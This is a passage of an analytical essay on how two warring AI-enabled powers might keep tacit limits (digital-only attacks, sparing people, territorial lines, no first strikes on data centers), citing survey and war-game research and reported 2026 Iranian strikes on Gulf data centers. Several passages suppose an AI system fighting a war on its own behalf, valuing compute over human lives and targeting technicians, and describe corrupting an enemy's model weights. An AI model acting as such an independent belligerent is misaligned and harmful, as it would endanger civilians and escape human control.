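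When the attack killed thousands of people, 42 percent of respondents supported airstrikes if it was digital, 55 percent if it was conventional and 62 percent if it was nuclear. If the respondents were spread evenly over the nine versions, about 120 people read each. The 13-point gap between digital and conventional attacks then has a margin of error of about 12 points, so the true gap could be anywhere from about 1 to 25 points. Kreps and Schneider did find a statistically significant difference between digital and physical attacks with the same kind of consequences.

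But 42 percent of people is a large share, and a government that listened to them would have answered a digital attack with a physical one. Kreps and Schneider also suggest explanations that might no longer hold after the first digital attack that kills thousands. For example, perhaps respondents couldn't imagine such an attack because none had happened.

Leal and Musgrave (2023) gave Americans descriptions of digital attacks that varied in several features at once. Respondents supported replies in kind, but were more willing to escalate when an attack caused more deaths and economic losses. According to The World's *Ladder theory part II* (2022), respondents thought billions of dollars of damage deserved the same retaliation as several deaths. A digital attack that only destroyed wealth could therefore create pressure for a physical reply.

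*Implausible Deniability and Escalation in the Gray Zone* (Sukin and Hedgecock, 2026) found a similar pattern among 735 cadets at the United States Military Academy. Each cadet read about a digital or armed attack on American forces in Somalia that caused four American and eight Somali casualties. The attacker was the Iranian army, insurgents sponsored by Iran, or insurgents with no named sponsor. The cadets then chose one response from a list that ran from doing nothing to a physical attack on a state.

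About a third of the cadets who read about a digital attack chose to reply with physical force, while only 12 percent of those who read about an armed attack chose a digital reply. Sukin and Hedgecock conclude that the cadets had a moderate preference for replying in kind, "stopping short of true firebreaks". They also classed 40.7 percent of the replies to digital attacks as escalation, against 5.0 percent of the replies to armed attacks. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because cadets answering an armed attack had fewer ways left to escalate. It is fairer to compare the cadets' choices with chance. After a digital attack by Iranian-sponsored insurgents, cadets escalated 54 percent of the time, compared with the 43 percent expected from random choices. Their escalation was usually restrained, and digital attacks made them less likely to choose a physical attack on a state.

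None of these respondents had to face the enemy's next move. *Wargames as Data* (2023) notes that survey experiments are short and struggle to include interaction between the two sides. War games do include it, and Kreps and Schneider report that American decision-makers in crisis games were more likely to ignore digital attacks than to answer them with military force. But Schneider found no evidence in the games that digital operations work well as signals, partly because people struggle to link the act to its effect. A and B would probably have to convey the limit by leaving some targets unbombed.

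All of this suggests that allowing digital attacks but forbidding physical ones slows escalation without stopping it. This limit may also depend on digital attacks being hard to trace. In *Responding to uncertainty*, Hedgecock and Sukin argue that support for retaliation depends most on how certain the victim is about who attacked and how soon it finds out. If they are right, better tools for tracing digital attacks would help A and B identify culprits but would also remove one reason people treat these attacks more leniently than physical ones.

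### Agreed competition

Rivals may also settle on limits within the digital contest. In 1965 the American strategist Herman Kahn wrote about the "agreed battle", in which both sides accept limits even if they have never discussed them and understand them somewhat differently. In *What Is Agreed Competition in Cyberspace?*, Fischerkeller and Harknett (2019) adapted the idea to digital rivalry short of war, which they call agreed competition. States are in constant contact through connected networks, so they can gain a great deal from many small operations and have good reason not to risk those gains in a war. Fischerkeller and Harknett believe that states have tacitly accepted an upper limit that excludes operations with effects equivalent to an armed attack. States are still working out what is acceptable below that limit, by acting and seeing how others respond.

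In *Persistent Engagement and Tacit Bargaining*, Fischerkeller (2018) based his account of tacit bargaining on Schelling's work. He argued that digital tools are as varied as atomic weapons, so limits on them also need to differ in kind.

Agreed competition is weaker support for the limit between A and B than it may seem. Its upper bound depends on an attack's effects, so malware that burst a dam would cross it. Agreed competition also describes only rivalry short of armed conflict. Fischerkeller and Harknett expect states that are already fighting to threaten escalation and to escalate, and recommend explicit bargaining over norms.

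Miller and Pollard (2019), in *Persistent Engagement, Agreed Competition and Deterrence in Cyberspace*, object that much of the competition in cyberspace is not agreed. The United States never accepted Chinese theft of intellectual property or Russian interference in its elections, and they think calling such acts "agreed" makes them look legitimate. They cite another critic, Max Smeets, who looked at the major intrusions against the United States and its allies and found it hard to see which ones anyone would consider acceptable.

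They also doubt that states can keep digital conflict separate from everything else. A government hacks for the same reasons it spies, trades and threatens, and its enemy may respond to a digital attack in any of these areas. A rule that covers only networks is also easy to evade. An agreement not to steal secrets by hacking achieves little if a state can get them by pressuring companies instead.

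The two sides of this debate disagree about why a 2015 agreement between Barack Obama and Xi Jinping failed. They agreed that neither country would support digital theft of intellectual property for commercial gain, but hackers based in China kept stealing American secrets. Fischerkeller blames explicit bargaining and argues that tacit bargaining would have suited the problem better. Miller and Pollard point out that states cheat. The secrets may have been worth more to China than the agreement, in which case a tacit understanding would have done no better. Model weights could be worth far more to an AI power at war than trade secrets are in peacetime.

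### When a digital attack can win the war

People may have shown restraint after digital attacks because most such attacks do little damage. Borghard and Lonergan (2019) expect physical replies only in rare circumstances because digital operations can do only limited harm. *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (2020) describes scholars who found little correlation between digital attacks and escalation and who reasoned the same way. *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (2020) adds that digital weapons may calm relations in ordinary times, by giving leaders a nonlethal option, and destabilise them in an acute crisis. A and B are well past ordinary times, and a digital attack could deprive either side of most of what it fights with.

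Suppose A's advantage rests on one AI that plans drone operations better than anything B has. If B copies the weights, it can use the same AI. It can also test the copy in private to find situations where the AI fails, then create those situations on the battlefield. A would lose its lead and could not get the copy back by retaliating. Stealing B's weaker model would gain A very little, so the usual threat to reply in kind would do little to deter B.

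Corrupting the weights of A's AI could be worse than deleting them, since A can restore deleted weights from an offline copy. A subtle change may go unnoticed and end up in every later copy, and once A suspects one, it may have to stop trusting the AI in the middle of a battle. If B alters an AI that chooses targets, that AI might even order a physical strike that nobody in A's government wanted, causing A to break the limit.

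The theft might not count as an act of war. Lawyers who judge attacks by their physical effects would probably class it as spying, because it breaks nothing and kills nobody. Miller and Pollard describe an apparent understanding among states that hacking for intelligence, or to prepare for a possible later attack, does not warrant escalation. But a government about to lose a war because of the theft might not respect that understanding.

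The limit can fail in this way even if both sides recognise it perfectly. Goldstein's value of 0.4 for mutual restraint is based on each side having an even chance of winning. If B's chance of winning the digital war is *p*, restraint is worth 0.8*p* to B, while a surprise physical attack on a restrained A is worth 0.3. Once *p* falls below 37.5 percent, B does better by attacking physically, even if B is certain that A never would. The same is true of A, so if the choice is made only once, the limit can hold only if the digital contest is fairly close.

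If the two sides face the decision every month, B has more reason to hold back its missiles. With a 25 percent chance of winning the digital war, B would hold back if it gave next month at least half the weight of this one. But at 12.5 percent, restraint is worth only 0.1 to B, the same as total war, so the prospect of future restraint gives it no reason to hold back. Fischerkeller and Harknett similarly worry that a state that keeps losing in agreed competition may deliberately escalate out of it. Fischerkeller concludes that a state with a lasting advantage has reason to restrain itself. If A is winning the digital war, it might have to leave B some chance of winning to keep it from launching its missiles.

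B's decision also becomes more urgent if digital attacks threaten the missiles themselves. Acton (2020) argues in *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation* that even an unfounded fear of losing nuclear weapons to a digital attack could create pressure to use them first. He adds that a state may mistake digital spying for an attack. An AI power would find it particularly hard to tell the two apart, because an intruder who can copy its weights may also be able to change them. If A finds B's hackers in the network that holds A's main AI, it may have to decide what to do before it knows whether they have stolen the weights, corrupted them or only looked around.

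This uncertainty has little effect on whether A and B can police the basic limit, since a missile strike is usually easy to notice and trace, and both sides have missiles to reply with. It matters much more if they try to add a second rule, such as "no corrupting model weights". In the earlier example of a repeated decision, a breach that went unnoticed for a year would raise the required weight from 0.4 to 0.93. A third state could also have corrupted the model. Farrell and Glaser point out that doubt about the culprit has one advantage, because a government that would rather not retaliate can avoid looking weak by acting as though it does not know who was responsible.

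A and B could make the basic limit safer by making digital attacks less decisive. Verified offline copies of their AIs' weights would help them recover from deletion, or from corruption after the copies were made, but wouldn't protect against theft. Theft matters least between powers whose AIs are about equally good. Those powers are also more likely to be fairly evenly matched in a digital conflict, which the limit depends on.

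## Machines may be attacked, people may not

A and B could instead draw the line between machines and people. Each side could then destroy any data center, drone or robot it could reach, by missile or malware, but killing even one person would cross the threshold.

A limit of no deaths is easier to recognise than a limit of a few. The same was true of sending people to Indochina, where Schelling described American aid to the French as limited to "material, not people". If B has wrecked thirty of A's machines and killed nobody, A can infer that B has a rule against killing people, but if B has killed two technicians, A cannot tell whether B would stop at two or at two thousand.

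The comparison has a weakness. The United States decided for itself how many Americans went to Indochina, and could choose to send none. The number of people who die in an attack on a machine depends partly on where the enemy has people work and sleep.

### Losing a drone and losing a crew

Two governments are more likely to find this limit without discussing it if people already treat the loss of a machine differently from the loss of a person. The political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg (2022), in *Wargame of Drones*, tested this with seven war games. He randomly assigned 28 people with military experience to small teams and gave each team 30 minutes to plan a response after a fictional country used a missile to shoot down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft over an American ally's territory. Four teams learned that the aircraft was a Predator drone. The other three learned that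 it was a crewed plane and that all four people aboard had died.

All three teams that lost a crew proposed military strikes, and none of the teams that lost a drone did. If three of the seven teams were going to propose strikes regardless of what they had lost, the chance that they would be the three that lost a crew is 1 in 35.

The teams' discussions support the same conclusion. One team agreed that "We are not going to war over a Predator", and a participant joked about where to bury the survivors. The teams that lost a drone still wanted to respond, for example with a diplomatic protest, fighter escorts for later flights or a threat to strike next time. Two of the three teams that lost a crew planned to send forces into enemy territory to recover the bodies. The crewed plane was also more expensive ($17 million, against about $4 million for the drone), but the teams that lost it never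 mentioned money.

Lin-Greenberg used surveys to separate the effect of a pilot's death from that of losing a crewed aircraft. For his dissertation, *Remote Controlled Restraint* (2019), he asked 78 military officers and 1,609 members of the American public how the United States should respond if a rival shot down one of its spy planes or drones. The table shows the share who chose the most severe of five options, a limited airstrike on the missile site. Its figures for the public combine versions of the scenario with a weak and a strong rival.

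| What the rival shot down | Officers choosing an airstrike | Public choosing an airstrike |
|---|---|---|
| Spy plane, pilot died | 57% | 27% |
| Spy plane, rival captured the pilot | 26% | 21% |
| Spy plane, US forces rescued the pilot | 32% | 16% |
| Drone | 21% | 8% |

Only about 20 officers read each version, so their percentages are rough. The pattern is clear among the public, about 400 of whom read each version. They were twice as likely to want an airstrike after a rescue as after the loss of a drone, although nobody died in either case. Lin-Greenberg suggests that officers may react to the attacker's willingness to kill as well as to the result.

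A and B might therefore disagree about the threshold. If B's missile hits a staffed data center and everyone escapes, B may believe it respected the limit, while A may believe B broke it by firing.

The same attitude makes people more willing to attack machines in the first place. In a scenario from another of Lin-Greenberg's surveys, an enemy attack aircraft approached a military base and did not answer the radio. Among officers, 51 percent thought it appropriate to shoot the aircraft down if it was a drone, compared with 10 percent if it had a pilot on board. In a sample of the public, the figures were 36 and 9 percent.

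UNIDIR (2023), the United Nations' disarmament research institute, warns that armed drones may make force look less risky to the state that uses them. Lin-Greenberg told MIT News that drones have made leaders willing to use force in more situations, but that the resulting clashes do not necessarily escalate. On that view, a limit that protected only people might lead to more attacks and still keep the war smaller.

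These results may apply only weakly to data centers. The studies concern single incidents, and Lin-Greenberg expects less restraint if repeated losses weaken a state's ability to fight, especially a state with few drones. One participant called the Predator "a mostly disposable asset", but if A's four data centers are equally large, losing one would reduce A's compute by a quarter. A would then have a strong military reason to retaliate even if nobody had died.

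### Iran and the United States in 2019

Real incidents follow a similar pattern. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone. Moscow denied having lost any aircraft and took no visible action. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet and a pilot died. Russia then bombed Turkish-backed rebels and imposed sanctions on Turkey. Because the drone left no body or prisoner, Moscow could more easily deny its loss and so avoid having to retaliate.

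Governments may also send drones on less important missions, in which case they would care less about losing them even if the lack of a crew made no difference. Lin-Greenberg replies that states do fly drones where the stakes are high, as China does over contested waters.

The clearest case came in June 2019, when Iran shot down an American surveillance drone worth $130 million. The United States said the drone had been in international airspace. President Donald Trump stressed that nobody had been in the drone and said that a person aboard would have made "a big, big difference".

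Trump nevertheless came close to ordering a strike that would have killed people. The targets were Iranian radar and missile batteries, according to the United States Institute of Peace (USIP). Trump said he stopped the strike ten minutes beforehand, after a general told him to expect 150 deaths, because that was not proportionate to the loss of a drone. A senior official said planes were already in the air, but Trump said in an interview quoted in DW's *Trump called off Iran strikes over potential death toll* (2019) that none had taken off and that he had not given final approval. The United States responded with a cyberattack instead.

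Iran appears to have observed the same line. An Iranian general said that his forces had chosen not to fire on a crewed American plane near the drone. According to The Hill, Trump said that the plane had carried 38 people, called Iran "very wise" for sparing it and said that the United States appreciated the decision. Within days, two hostile governments had publicly acknowledged the distinction between crewed and uncrewed aircraft.

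This is good evidence that enemies can recognize the line, but weaker evidence that they will keep to it. Trump had other reasons to hold back, since he had long opposed being drawn into a war in the Middle East (Fortune, 2019). By his own account, he asked about deaths only when the forces were ready to strike. The targets were also machines, and the people expected to die were presumably working on or near them.

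### Keeping the number at zero

This limit is appealing partly because deaths can be counted. Two governments might argue for months about how much compute an attack destroyed, but they don't need a common measure of damage to agree on whether anyone died. A side that loses many machines may also be able to build more while the war continues, so it has less reason to treat each loss as final.

The death count is less reliable than it seems, because the attacked country's officials are best placed to make it and may want to exaggerate. If A announces that a strike killed 30 technicians, B's satellites can show that the building's roof was destroyed but probably not whether anyone was inside.

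Data centers have staff, so an attacker may also kill people by accident. Suppose each side strikes only at night and after a warning, and each strike has a 1 percent chance of killing someone. B could destroy A's four data centers in four strikes, with about a 4 percent chance of killing anyone. A would need two hundred strikes to destroy all of B's, with about an 87 percent chance of killing someone. The two sides could agree to overlook accidents, but they would then have to guess how many were too many, which a limit of zero was meant to avoid.

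The limit also gives each side a reason to put people next to its machines. In Lin-Greenberg's survey, officers were far less willing to shoot down an intruding aircraft if it had a pilot aboard. A government that expected the same restraint from its enemy could house workers' families inside its data centers, and the enemy would have to leave those buildings alone or break the limit. The government would not always need to move anyone, since data centers may already be in cities, as Goldstein points out.

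People far from the target could die too. If the compute that B destroys also runs A's hospitals and water supply, deaths could continue for weeks. A and B might try to exempt data centers that serve civilians, but each could secretly move its military AI into them. A rule against attacking any data center would avoid this problem, but it would also protect the machines.

An obvious alternative to this limit is a ban on attacking civilians. Schelling listed the distinction between combatants and noncombatants among those that enemies readily recognise. If soldiers are already dying at the front, "no civilians" may seem more natural than "no people". Both rules protect a passer-by, but only "no people" protects a soldier guarding a data center. The two sides might also disagree about whether some people, such as an engineer who repairs military drones, count as civilians.

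### What each side has to lose

A and B both have people and machines, so if one side killed people, the other could retaliate in kind. This threat deters a breach only if the side considering it minds losing people. Goldstein notes that an AI fighting for itself may have no civilians to lose. Even a government might care more about compute than about its population if it relied on AI instead of workers and soldiers.

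Suppose total war would destroy half of each side's machines and kill half its people, while a war within the limit would destroy as many machines but kill nobody. The table shows how much two different powers would lose, as a share of everything they value.

| What the power values | Loss in total war | Loss within the limit | Saving from the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| People 80%, machines 20% | 50% | 10% | 40 points |
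| People 1%, machines 99% | 50% | 49.5% | 0.5 points |

The limit would save the second power only half a point, so that power would break it for any military advantage worth more. If the enemy redirected missiles from people to machines, and the share of machines destroyed rose from 50 to 51 percent, the second power would lose more under the limit than in total war.

Such a power could understand the line, predict that its enemy would recognise the same line, and know which missile would cross it, yet have almost no reason not to fire. Testing whether the two sides would find the same line would not reveal this problem.

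The second power might lose very little by sparing the enemy's people, since it gains nothing from their deaths as such. But it would object to the other half of the rule, which lets the enemy destroy its machines. Its ability to kill people is also one of the few things it could trade for the safety of those machines. It would therefore do better to offer instead to spare the enemy's cities if the enemy spares its compute.

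Goldstein suggests a version of this, based on a 1955 proposal by the physicist Leo Szilard. The two sides would publish "price lists" that might, for example, match each human city to a compute cluster. A government that cares mainly about people might gladly accept, because it would save cities by giving up attacks on machines. But nothing about a city shows how much compute it is worth, so they would probably have to state the exchange rate openly and believe each other. That would be difficult for A and B, who distrust every message.

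### When neither side minds losing people

Now suppose both belligerents are AI powers that put 99 percent of the value on machines. Neither could deter the other by threatening its population. Their indifference would give people a little protection, because a missile fired at a town could not be used against a data center. But neither side would have much reason to spare a data center because it was next to a town, or a power station because a hospital needed it.

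Each side would want to protect the technicians who keep its own machines working and kill the enemy's technicians, since killing them would be a way to disable compute. If robots could do the repairs, the technicians would no longer be worth attacking, but their own side would no longer have a reason to protect them.

Even a fairly small concern for human life might make a difference. Suppose a breach is worth 2 points out of 100 to an AI power but would lead to a total war that kills half the people it could have spared. The AI power does better to hold back if it assigns more than 4 of the 100 points to those people's survival. An AI's developers, or a government that still controls it, might be able to secure that much concern even if they could not make it value people above compute.

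Otherwise, bystanders would need a protector who cares about them and can damage something the warring powers value. Suppose a third state, C, supplies chips or electricity to both AI powers and threatens to cut off whichever of them kills civilians. If an AI power would gain 2 points from a deadly attack and lose 10 if C cut it off, it does better to hold back when it thinks C is more than 20 percent likely to carry out the threat.

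The threat could work even if neither AI power cared about the victims, but C would have to find out which of them was responsible, and each could try to make the other look guilty. C would also lose its influence once the AI powers could make their own chips and electricity, or seize C's factories and power stations.

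## Borders and territory as limits

Under a rule about places, A and B would only need to know where an attack landed, not which weapon caused the damage or whether anyone died. Each could attack freely in an area that both recognised, and the first attack outside it would cross the threshold. Schelling's map test, in which most people stopped their armies at the river, is his most direct evidence that enemies could find such a line without talking.

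### Two commanders and a river

Each person in the test commanded one of two forces on the same map and drew the line that their troops would occupy. Each commander wanted as much land as possible without a fight, and knew that the other did too. Neither could change the orders once the troops had left. The troops would fight if the two lines overlapped, and they would also fight over any appreciable gap between the lines.

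The rule about gaps makes this test harder than dividing $100 without talking. A player who cautiously claims $40 still gets it if the other claims $60 or less. But a commander who stops short of the obvious line leaves a gap that may start a fight, so both commanders have to pick exactly the same line.

Fourteen of the 22 people who commanded one force drew their line exactly along the river. So did 14 people in the other group, which had between 21 and 23 members. Two commanders chosen at random, one from each group, would therefore have avoided a fight about 40 percent of the time.

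The river's record is poor if a mismatch means war, but no other line would have done nearly as well. Someone who chose the river had almost a two-thirds chance of matching a random opponent. Eight people in one group and seven in the other drew other lines, and only one of the 56 possible pairs between them matched, so anyone who avoided the river had less than a 5 percent chance of a match.

Schelling saw that a commander could have divided the land less arbitrarily by choosing among the roads than by using the river. But with four equally plausible roads, two commanders who both favoured roads would pick the same one only a quarter of the time.

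He thought the river would also be a stable line once the armies were moving, because retreating troops could hold there just as a negotiator can hold at 50 percent. The attacker could push them back to the river without seeming to want everything beyond it.

A shoreline has the same advantage in a stronger form. After the Chinese civil war, the Communists held the mainland and the Nationalists held Formosa, now usually called Taiwan. Schelling accepted that the water favoured the defender, but he thought the line was also stable because an island is a single unit. If the Nationalists had given up part of it, nothing would have marked where they would stop. Keeping part of the mainland would have been unstable for the same reason. An army on land can always advance a little further, but an invasion across the sea is clearly not a small adjustment. The actual line was less tidy, because the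 Nationalists also kept Quemoy and other small islands close to the mainland. The Communists shelled Quemoy heavily in 1958.

A line can also stand out even if no physical feature marks it. Schelling thought that the 38th parallel, a line of latitude, was a powerful focus for a stalemate in Korea. Its main rival was the country's narrow waist, which would have been a shorter line to defend. The parallel had the advantage of having already divided the country before the war.

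### Old frontiers and new borders

Schelling noticed that many kinds of precedent have more influence than their logical or legal force justifies. One strike settlement or international debt settlement often sets the pattern for the next, even when the circumstances differ. If the same is true of territory, enemies should find it easier to settle on a line people already know than on one that makes more military sense.

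Carter and Goemans (2011), in *The Making of the Territorial Order*, tested this idea on international borders. They collected data on new borders created by secession, partition and the use of force in the twentieth century. States tended to draw these borders along existing administrative frontiers, such as the edge of a province, rather than according to nationality or ease of defense. Borders that followed an older frontier later had fewer territorial disputes, and the disputes that did arise were much less likely to lead to a military confrontation.

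Carter and Goemans explain this in terms close to Schelling's. An old frontier lets two governments settle a hard bargain quickly. It also helps people on both sides coordinate for years afterwards, because everyone needs to know where one government's authority ends. In a second article, *The temporal dynamics of new international borders* (2014), Carter and Goemans found that borders on old frontiers became stable much faster than other borders.

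The comparison doesn't prove that the choice of line caused the peace, since governments that get on well may be more willing to keep the old frontier. Suppose 50 of 100 new borders follow a friendly separation and 50 follow a hostile one. Friendly neighbours keep the old frontier 80 percent of the time and have a later dispute 10 percent of the time. For hostile neighbours, both figures are 40 percent. Even if the choice of line made no difference, there would be disputes over 20 percent of the borders on old frontiers, compared with about 33 percent of the others. Researchers can adjust for some of these differences between separations, but not for ill will that nobody recorded.

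Old frontiers may also last because other governments support them. Under the international legal principle of *uti possidetis*, new states generally inherit the boundaries of the colonies or provinces they replace. A government that rejects such a boundary therefore risks a dispute with other governments as well as its neighbour. A and B might get no such support for a line they improvised in the third week of a war. They would also be trying to agree on where missiles may land, which is a different question from who will govern the territory in the long term.

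Historical borders can also encourage disputes when several of them compete. Abramson and Carter (2016), in *The Historical Origins of Territorial Disputes*, mapped boundaries from between the Peace of Westphalia (1648) and the start of the French Revolution (1789), and compared them with the territorial claims that states made after the Congress of Vienna (1815). States were more likely to make claims where competing historical borders existed. They found that the old boundaries could still coordinate people, which gave leaders a reason to claim land along them apart from any valuable resources or strategic importance it had.

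An old border is a good candidate for a limit if it is the only one both sides remember. But if A and B are fighting over a province that has changed hands twice in a century, each can point to a historical border that puts the province on its own side.

### Home, abroad and in orbit

A and B already make digital attacks on each other's data centers, so a new territorial limit could only cover physical attacks. They might spare each other's homelands and fight over what each owns elsewhere, spare every country not in the war, or confine the fighting to Earth and leave satellites alone.

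Suppose B runs 30 percent of its compute at home, 60 percent in rented data centers in a neutral state, C, and 10 percent on satellites. The table shows what A could physically attack under each rule.

| Target | Spare homelands | Spare third countries | Spare orbit |
|---|---|---|---|
| B's data center at home | Forbidden | Permitted | Permitted |
| B's rented data center in C | Permitted | Forbidden | Permitted |
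| B's satellite carrying AI chips | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden |
| Station in B that controls the satellite | Forbidden | Permitted | Permitted |
| B's warship in international waters | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |

A rule can protect equipment without protecting its owner's ability to use it. For example, A could obey the rule about orbit and still cut B off from its satellites by bombing the station on the ground.

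Suppose A's four data centers, all on its own territory, hold 90 percent of its compute, and its satellites hold the other 10 percent. Each rule then leaves a different share of the two sides' compute open to physical attack.

| Rule | A's compute exposed | B's compute exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Spare homelands | 10% | 70% |
| Spare third countries | 100% | 40% |
| Spare orbit | 90% | 90% |
| Spare homelands and third countries | 10% | 10% |

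A would prefer to spare homelands, and B would prefer to spare third countries. Both rules are simple and differ in kind from their alternatives, so each side can propose an obvious limit that suits it. The experiments by Crawford and colleagues suggest that the two sides could easily fail to choose the same one. Sparing orbit treats both sides equally but protects very little.

Sparing both homelands and third countries treats the two sides equally and protects 90 percent of each side's compute. Two enemies listing the places they would spare might not think of the same combination, but they could reach much the same result by fighting only where they are already fighting. If the war began over the disputed province, the province is an obvious place to confine it. The side losing there would then have to accept defeat or widen the war. Schelling thought a government might accept a limited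 defeat, because once it broke the old rules, nobody could be sure of finding new ones in time.

Unlike a list of protected buildings, a rule that spares the whole homeland covers places the enemy has not found, so B could protect its data centers without revealing where they are. But A and B would have to agree on what counts as homeland. Neither could include the disputed province, since their armies are already fighting there, and each might have distant islands or military bases that it regards as home and the other does not.

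Suppose A is at war with B, whose armed forces rent computers in a third country, C. A third country's border is often clearer than the edge of a war zone, and C has its own reasons to defend its border. If A fires a missile at a data center in C, it could gain a second enemy. C's protection is weaker if A decides that C has already taken sides by renting computers to B's armed forces. Strikes on data centers in the Gulf have already hit third-country soil.

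A may also be unable to tell which buildings in C run B's models. In one of Schelling's tests, two parachutists had landed apart and needed to meet without communicating. One knew where the other was, while the other knew only that the partner had this information. Nearly everyone who knew the partner's position walked all the way there, and most of the partners stayed put. The pair had to rely on the only information they shared. Similarly, if B knows that A can't identify the data centers B uses in C, B can't expect A to follow a rule that depends on identifying them. A can spare all of C's data centers or none, so it has to treat those that run only C's hospitals and banks the same way as those that B rents.

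Orbit, like a shoreline, is a clear boundary, since a target is either in orbit or not. A missile that destroys a satellite leaves a cloud of debris that many countries can track. The debris may damage the attacker's own satellites, which gives both sides a reason not to fire first. Blinding a satellite with a laser or jamming its signal produces no debris and may look like a technical fault. Sparing satellites could also put a side at a military disadvantage, because they may guide enemy drones at the front. If B's drones depend on satellites more than A's do, A would gain a great deal from attacking them first.

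All three lines suit states better than they suit an AI system that fights on its own behalf. Such a system may have copies in twenty countries, including its enemy's, and no place it regards as home, unless people have given it a territory, as some have proposed. A rule that spared homelands would benefit its human enemies, but it would benefit the AI system only to the extent that its computers were inside a protected area.

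### Copies that cross borders

Schelling's commanders were fighting over land, and the line on the map decided how much each got. An AI power may care more about keeping its models running than about holding land. A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, which a 10-gigabit-per-second connection can send in about 13 minutes. If power A threatened power B's domestic data centers, B could copy its best model to a third country before A's missiles were ready.

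Because work can be moved across borders, it is harder to judge what each side gives up by respecting a line. Suppose the two sides had settled on sparing third countries, and B then moved half of the work it does at home to C. The limit would now shelter 75 percent of B's work instead of 60 percent, so A would give up more by keeping it. A might suspect that B had proposed the rule in order to make the move.

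Losing ground is also a less reliable sign of weakness. An army that gives up a province usually loses roads, factories and recruits, but B could lose the province and keep all its models. A might therefore doubt that stopping at the river would leave B less dangerous, and push on.

Digital attacks make it hard to keep third countries out of the war. B's hackers might reach A through computers in C and two other states, without any of the three knowing. If a rule to "spare third countries" covered every computer that an attack passed through, both sides would probably break it every night. If it covered only the place where the damage occurred, B could use C as a base that A was not allowed to bomb. If it covered only physical attacks, routing a digital attack through C would not break it, but A still could not bomb the computers there.

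A defender of territorial limits can reply that a model is only useful with chips to run it, and chips need a building, cooling and a large supply of electricity. None of these can be moved across a border in 13 minutes, as a model can. If A destroyed everything that B rented in C, B could copy its models home but would have only 40 percent of its old compute to run them on. B could truck in more chips, but it would still need somewhere to plug them in, and a large new data center usually takes more than a year to build. Because the buildings don't move, satellites can photograph them, and each side can see whether the other has attacked them.

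The strength of this reply depends on how much compute the war effort needs. One copy of a trillion-weight model can fit on a single large server. If B needs only a few copies to plan its campaigns, it can hide them almost anywhere, and territorial limits will not contain them. If B needs thousands of servers to steer its drones, or wants to train a better model during the war, it depends on a few sites that it cannot move or easily hide.

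The same difference affects how tempted A is to break the limit. If B can run what it needs from a few hidden servers, the limit protects little of B's military strength. A also has little reason to break it, because bombing data centers in C would gain A little and might bring C into the war. If B depends on the large sites, the limit is worth far more to B, but A also has far more to gain by destroying them first.

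## No first strike on data centers

The last of the four limits bars A and B from hitting each other's data centers with missiles, drones or bombs, though they could go on attacking them through computer networks. A complete ban would bind each side whatever the other did, while a no-first-strike rule would let each side strike data centers once the other had struck one of its own.

The no-first-strike rule lets the victim reply in kind without breaking it, which makes the threat of a reply more credible. But the first strike also removes the rule's only restraint. If B destroys one of A's data centers, the rule doesn't specify whether A should destroy one or fifty in return. The two sides also have to agree on who struck first, and events in 2026 suggest this may be harder than it sounds.

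### The strikes of 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026, and Iran fired drones and missiles at targets across the Gulf. On March 1, Iranian drones hit two data centers in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. A third AWS site, in Bahrain, was damaged by what Amazon called "a drone strike in close proximity", according to The Record's *Iranian drone strikes hit Amazon data centers in Gulf, disrupting cloud services*. Just Security's legal analysis, *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, points out that the drone may have narrowly missed the data center or had another target.

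Iran's strikes on Amazon Web Services (AWS) facilities in the UAE and Bahrain were probably the first deliberate air strikes on data centers in any war, according to *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026). They interrupted banking, payments and delivery apps. AWS spreads each region over several zones so that customers can survive the loss of one, but Iran hit two of the three zones in the UAE, and a second zone in Bahrain went down in April. In September, AWS said it could not recover data stored only in Bahrain or only in one of the UAE zones, according to *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (Markovic, 2026).

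Iran's Fars news agency said that Iran deliberately targeted the Bahrain site "to identify the role of these centers" in supporting enemy military and intelligence work. RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, by two researchers at the British defence institute, considers it highly unlikely that Iran knew whether American or Israeli forces were using the sites. It suggests three motives that could all have applied: to harm the Gulf states and American technology companies, to disrupt any military work at the sites, and to make ordinary people feel the effects of the war.

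Ten days later, another Iranian news agency, Tasnim, listed about 30 sites linked to Google, Microsoft, Palantir, IBM, Nvidia and Oracle as "enemy technology infrastructure", according to the digital rights organisation SMEX. In April, Iran's Revolutionary Guards threatened Nvidia, Microsoft, Apple and other American companies and warned their employees to leave their workplaces. Days later, Iran threatened Stargate UAE, a planned AI data center in Abu Dhabi backed by OpenAI, according to TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026).

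The other side appears to have struck data centers too, but accounts differ. Moffet and Travers (2026) write in *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* that American and Israeli forces bombed at least two in Tehran on March 5, in response to the AWS strikes. SMEX gives the same number, citing civil society reports that linked one site to the Revolutionary Guards. A CNN article from August, republished by Egypt Independent as *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026), mentions one Iranian data center and names only the United States as the attacker. It counts at least five data centers attacked by Iran and the United States combined.

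Fighting resumed in July after a lull, and on July 21 the Revolutionary Guards claimed to have destroyed Amazon's main data center in Bahrain with cruise missiles. Bahraini officials said they had intercepted the attack, according to International Business Times' *Iran Claims Cruise Missile Strike Amazon Data Infrastructure In Bahrain* (2026), and AWS did not confirm any damage. The AWS status page could not show whether the attack had succeeded because the region had already been offline for months. Iran said it attacked because Amazon supplied cloud services for American military intelligence and because the United States had struck an unfinished Iranian nuclear power plant.

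By late November the fighting had stopped again, though an American naval blockade continued. Mohsen Rezaei, head of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, then threatened US-linked data centers if the United States launched new strikes on Iran (Cook, 2026, *Iran threatens US-owned data centers*). He told CNN, "This time we will also target artificial intelligence data centers" (quoted in Landymore, 2026, *Local Americans Beg Iran to Blow Up the Data Centers*). Nobody had reported an attack connected with the threat when CircleID's *Iran Threatens US-Owned Data Centers in the Middle East if War Resumes* covered it on November 30.

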